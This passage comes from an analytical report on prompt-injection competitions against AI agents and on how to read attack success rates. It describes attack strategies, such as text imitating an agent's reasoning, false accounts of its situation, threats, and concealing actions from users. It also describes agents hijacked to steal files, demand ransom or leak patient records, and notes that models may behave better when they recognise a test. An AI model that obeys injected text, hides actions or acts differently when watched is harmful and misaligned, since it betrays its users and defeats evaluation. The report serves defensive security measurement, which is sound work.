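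An attack often failed when the researchers retried it, even on the model it had originally broken. They could run each attack only once per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Broad classes of attack

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. A typical attempt combined about four of them. The most successful strategies were text that imitated the agent's own reasoning, instructions to stop being cautious, and promises or threats. Their success rates were between 4.0% and 4.3%, not far above the overall 3.2%. The best strategies for coding agents were mostly different from those for tool-use or computer-use agents.

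The most widely successful attack template gave the agent a false account of its situation. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. No single version worked everywhere, and a filter might easily learn to recognise this template. But owners of agents in very different products would have faced much the same attack, so they have good reason to share what they find.

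### One step of an attack path

A complete attack on an agent has several stages, and the Arena tested only the middle of the path:

| Stage | In the Arena |
|---|---|
| Learn what the agent is doing and which tools it has | Gray Swan showed participants the conversation so far and the exact action required |
| Place text where the agent will read it | Already done |
| Get past separate filters | Gray Swan left filters out and asked vendors to switch them off |
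| Get the agent to act and hide it | Tested |
| Profit from the action | Not tested |

An analyst can use the Arena's success rates for the fourth stage but needs other evidence for the rest. For example, someone attacking a real mailbox may not know that it contains an email about a deadline, let alone the identifier the agent needs to mark that email as read.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker plants one text and can't respond to what the agent does. That is reasonable in terms of the attacker's knowledge, but the bound isn't strict. The rates average the attempts of beginners and experts, so an expert with the same information could do better. They also count many harmful actions as failures because the agent's reply revealed them. An attacker who can keep trying or interact with the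 agent over several turns might also succeed more often.

### The 2025 competition

The Arena followed a larger competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in prizes and reported nearly 2,000 participants (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou, Lin and colleagues analysed the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

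| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Harmful behaviours | 44 | 41 |
| Attacker | A user or an outsider | An outsider |
| Reply must hide the attack | No | In most scenarios |

The overall success rates, 3.4% and 3.2%, are close by coincidence and don't show that models' resistance to attack stayed the same. In 2025 the attacker could be the person talking to the agent. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a user persuades a medical assistant over several messages to disclose another patient's records. An attacker in the Arena could use only one piece of text and had to keep the real user from noticing the attack.

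In both competitions, general capability was a poor guide to robustness, and attacks often transferred between models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the 2025 results, Zou put the share that transferred at 15–50%. Most agents broke a given rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

Zou and colleagues turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark, and developers began to report scores on benchmarks of this kind. Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of successful attacks in the Arena, did much worse on one from Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single very strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model must have been much harder to break in some scenarios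 than in others.

### Newer models and later rounds

Developers have since replaced the models in the Arena. Anthropic alone has released several generations, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The competition's success rates now describe old models, but its methods are still in use.

Anthropic stopped using the 2025 benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. TechFeed reported that the replacement, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the UK and US institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely effective attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time in one attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the success rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. The Decoder reported rates within 15 attempts of 2.6% for Claude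 Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, and that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test with 129 browser scenarios.

This is a real improvement against a demanding set of attacks, but the set is fixed. Gray Swan also gives developers the Arena attacks that worked on their models, to help them improve. A developer that trains on those attacks may do better against similar ones than against new kinds of attack.

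In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the new benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 had become more likely to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the problem as text that users paste in themselves. An attack tree for an office assistant should include that route, because an employee who copies part of a customer's email into a request makes the attacker's words look like the employee's own.

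Smaller models have also become better at resisting injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Such work often involves reading large amounts of outside text, so resistance to injection matters at least as much for these models as for the most capable ones.

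OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The second figure means that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked, but nobody can use it to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude, because the attacks and scenarios differ. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, a problem Anthropic had also met. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks automatically.

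Some developers publish much less. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Buyers could not tell from Google's documents whether Gemini had improved since the Arena. Dziemian and colleagues did find an improvement when they repeated the stored attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

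Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model released in November, shows how much results can vary for one model. Reflection AI first planted the same message in every test, which worked on Beam 3.1% of the time in one set of tasks and 3.6% in another. Adding a short instruction to treat tool results as data reduced these rates to 0.3% and zero. On the first set of tasks, the same instruction cut the success rate against another open model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%.

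Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that can make up to 200 attempts per scenario and learn from earlier ones. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade could find a working attack in most scenarios. The instruction is easy to add and clearly worth adding, but the near-zero rates came from a message that nobody had adapted to get around the instruction.

Gray Swan has continued the Arena with five more rounds between early 2026 and August. Reflection AI is co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which people attack production agents, including the software that companies run around their models.

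## What an attack success rate can show about resilience

The Arena's success rates depend not only on the models but also on who attacked, how many tries the attackers got and what counted as success. Two papers examine how much we can conclude from such rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two success rates means that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test in which every attack failed should change anyone's mind.

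Both papers take most of their examples from jailbreaks, but their reasoning also applies to attacks on agents. Neither paper opposes red teaming in general, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that only look for examples of bad behaviour and don't try to measure how often it occurs.

### A rate as an estimate

Suppose researchers test two jailbreaks on the same model, and a new one succeeds 65% of the time while an established one succeeds 40% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they use the 65% to estimate the chance that someone from the wider patient population would survive three years on the new treatment. Calling the treatment "superior"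 takes a further judgement, since it might have worse side effects or cost too much.

An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and comparing two rates means little unless two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. If the trial had measured two-year survival on the new treatment and three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

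To say exactly what a rate should measure, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

| Part | What it defines | What represents it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which outcomes count as a successful attack | A judge, which can be a person, a list of keywords or a language model |
| Goal distribution | What attackers want, and how often they want each thing | A fixed set of requests or scenarios |
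| Conditions | What attackers know, can reach and can spend | The access, methods and budget that the testers had |

An ordinary threat model covers much of this, but it doesn't usually include how often attackers pursue each goal. Without those frequencies, an average over many goals has no clear meaning.

### Requests that stand in for attackers' goals

The requests in a test can be a poor match for the harms the testers want to measure. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited complying with one and clearly allowed complying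 with two. The other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Harmful goals also differ. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets malicious instructions while doing a legitimate task. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks. The mildest task was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was sending the user's largest files to the attacker, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

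Attacks achieved some of the five goals far more than 57% of the time and others far less. Getting the agent to run a malicious program and stealing the files were both severe, but the first was easy and the second was harder. If an analyst used the average rate for both steps in an attack tree, they would overestimate the likelihood of the theft and underestimate that of the malicious program, so the tree needs a separate rate for each goal.

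### One try and the best of many

Most disputes about conceptual coherence, or whether two success rates measure the same thing, are about how many tries an attack gets. Huang and colleagues compared two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the method with the 89% rate had generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the other had generated one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The two rates therefore measured different things and don't show which method was better.

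The winning method had varied the model's sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by giving the same model 100 harmful prompts, 49 times each under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under every setting except the highest temperatures. But when they counted a prompt as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the success rate rose markedly with temperature.

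The two results are compatible because a higher temperature spreads the chance of success over more prompts. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each prompt gets one try or 49. At a higher temperature, suppose the first 20 prompts succeed 84% of the time and the other 80 succeed 4% of the time. The average for one try is still 20%, but about 89% of the prompts succeed at least once in 49 tries. These numbers are invented, but the experiment found the same pattern, with many prompts becoming less likely to succeed and others going from almost no chance to a small one.

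Repeated tries may also explain much of why sophisticated jailbreaks appear so powerful. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but tried the plain request, their baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times at a high temperature and got 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but anyone who proposes a new attack should at least show that it succeeds more often than 50 tries of the plain request.

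The number of tries can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two jailbreaks on a small open model called Vicuna:

| Attack | Original allowance | Success | Revised allowance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | Up to 25 responses | 64% | Up to 5 responses | 16% |
| Setting the request in a story | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |

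Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal.

Agents show the same effect. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As with Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate would have risen much further if the tries had been independent, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. An attack tree should use the rate for repeated tries unless the attacker gets only one chance, for instance when the attack is text in a report that the agent reads once.

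### Judges that miscount

In the experiments on repeated tries, Chouldechova and colleagues assumed that the judge made no mistakes. They then worked out what happens when it does. If an attack's true success rate is a, the rate that testers should expect to measure is:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the measured rates differ. Their figures imply these error rates:

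| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised (t) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would conclude that system A is safer, even though the success rates differ only because the judge made different mistakes on the two systems' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

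False successes distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best models. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy when they tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in three ways. Translating a request into a language rare in training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword check, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The translation attack ranked first of the eight on the first two measures and last on the third.

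The keyword check counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and many of the answers to translated requests neither refused nor helped. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for the classifier only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those were only translations. The language model was probably more accurate here, although Nguyen and colleagues had not checked it against human labels.

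*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check, in which people rated 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 were. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the ratings makes clear that most responses were harmless. Four other judges, tested on the same kind of material, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. That result probably exaggerates how bad they are in ordinary use, because the test included only responses that one judge had flagged and left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right.

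Errors also build up over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 harmless responses. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 tries per request, so even an excellent judge would have many chances to make a mistake.

This casts some doubt on the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from plain requests, because their judge was the classifier that had miscounted translations, and the high temperature they used produces more incoherent text. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same model at an ordinary temperature. With one response per request, none of the 50 plain requests succeeded according to any of the three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by the keyword check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. One of the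 researchers read the responses and estimated about 42%, using informal criteria. Repetition clearly does break the model's refusals, but perhaps for half as many requests as the classifier counted.

Attacks on agents are often easier to judge than attacks that only produce text, because records show whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file, while text needs interpretation. The Arena's scores for concealment are therefore less certain than its scores for actions.

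### Attackers who adapt

Even with a fair number of tries and an accurate judge, a low attack success rate may only reflect weak attacks. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks in AgentDojo much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for that model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace and holding others back for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

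The model is two years old, so neither figure describes current agents. But the gap between them shows how little a low success rate for known attacks can reveal about how well a system would resist an attacker who studies it first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 published defences (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but they let through more than 90% of attacks designed to get around them.

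In the probabilistic threat model, the fixed test and the adaptive test have different conditions. A developer can legitimately report the result of the fixed test, for instance to show that an update has stopped a known attack, but it is a mistake to use that result as an estimate for attackers who can change their approach.

### How much a clean result is worth

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was prompted by a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Kaur offers a way to work out how reassuring such a result should be.

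The calculation compares two hypotheses about a system. Under one, it produces a harmful result at an unacceptable rate, p_u. Under the other, it does so at a lower and acceptable rate, p_s. If the test consists of n independent prompts and none of them succeeds, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from an unsafe system divided by the chance of one from a safe system. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after a clean result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

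Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable one is 0.05%. The unsafe system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts and the safe one has a 77% chance, a ratio of 0.77. If someone thought the two were equally likely before the test, a pass would lower their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

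The same test is much more informative about commoner harms. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on only 138 prompts halves the odds that the system is unsafe, and a clean result on all 520 cuts them about fourteenfold. The rarer the harm, the more prompts it takes. Here the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable one:

| Unacceptable rate | Prompts to cut the odds 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
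|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far a test must cut the odds depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the test has to cut the odds 100-fold. That is feasible for a harm with a 1% rate, but a harm with a 0.001% rate would require more than 900,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about such rare harms instead of building bigger benchmarks.

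A test in which no attack succeeds still puts an upper limit on the harm rate, whatever the test's size. Zero successes in 520 prompts means, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.57%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but an attack that works in one scenario out of 50 could still produce it.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the unsafe system would average about five failures in 520 prompts and the safe one between two and three, so even a single failure fits the safe system better. The comparison applies only to the harm rate. If the owner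 wants to know whether an attack is possible at all, one failure that testers can reproduce proves that it is, which 520 refusals could not rule out.

### When the prompts are not independent

Kaur's formula assumes that each prompt is a separate draw with the same chance of success. Benchmarks seldom work like that, because their makers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of prompts by:

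1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. With 25 per template, they give about as much as 153.

When an expert changes each attempt in response to the last, the attempts are not independent, so a campaign of a hundred attempts is one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person, or at least with nothing carried over. A developer who counts each attempt as a separate trial can make a short exercise look like overwhelming evidence.

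The prompts also have to resemble what the system will face, because a clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for inputs like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. If every known AgentDojo attack had failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula would have given a reassuring number, but the attacks CAISI developed could still have worked just as well. Kaur acknowledges this limit and would rather researchers collect real attack traffic than enlarge existing benchmarks.

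### A test has to tell safe systems from unsafe ones

The calculation works for any kind of red teaming if the two harm rates are replaced by the test's chances of success against an unsafe system and against a safe one. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against either. Whatever happens in the exercise is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result shows nothing about which kind of system the team attacked. Kaur's illustrative figures show how much this matters:

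| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | How much one failed campaign cuts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Not at all |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold |

All three campaigns could have the same 90% success rate against vulnerable systems, so a high attack success rate doesn't prove that a test is good. A test that used the judge that counted translations as successes could end up in the first row, because it would record successes even against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

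To estimate the first column, testers need to measure how often their methods work on a control system known to be vulnerable. Kaur found that developers often build such systems but rarely report the result. The second column is harder to estimate, because it requires a system that everyone accepts is safe. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test makes both estimates less reliable.

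A developer needs more data to show that a defence has improved a system than to get a clean result. They would need about 3,700 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With only a few hundred, they could easily miss a defence that halves the harm rate.

### What a usable number comes with

An attack tree can use a success rate only if its source states the threat model, the number of attempts, the judge and the sample size. The threat model should include whether the attackers could adapt to the defences. ATAG's database lists no fields for the number of attempts or the judge, so a user can't tell whether the rates it multiplies were measured under compatible conditions.

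A report should state the number of attempts and what the percentage counts, since 5% of attempts and 5% of scenarios are very different results. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, and trying unmodified requests the same number of times as a baseline. In its mid-2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed success rates for several attempt counts.

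Readers need the judge's definition of success, its passing score, and evidence that it agrees with people on each system and each type of attack. The judge should preferably not be the model that guided the attack, because the attack may be tuned to that judge in particular. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that two of their attacks had this problem.

An attack success rate should come with exact counts of successes and independent trials, in the same unit. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers for a harm rate. Even exact counts can mislead. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so nobody can work out how often a single response was harmful.

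Anthropic's later browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5 come closer to what is needed. Anthropic states that an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and that it calculated each success rate as a share of the attacks the model encountered, based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. With the newest safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Over 100 attempts, that averages between one and two successes per environment, but the average doesn't show whether the attacker broke into most environments once or twice or into a few of them many times, which an owner would need to know if attackers can keep trying.

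Anthropic also published the rates with the older safeguards, 7.6%, and with none, 8.0%. The 8.0% serves as a control, because it shows that the attacker could break the model and that the 1.4% was not just the result of weak attacks. Comparing these two rates also gives an estimate of resilience that the finished product's rate alone can't provide. If the safeguards failed, each attack would be nearly six times as likely to succeed.
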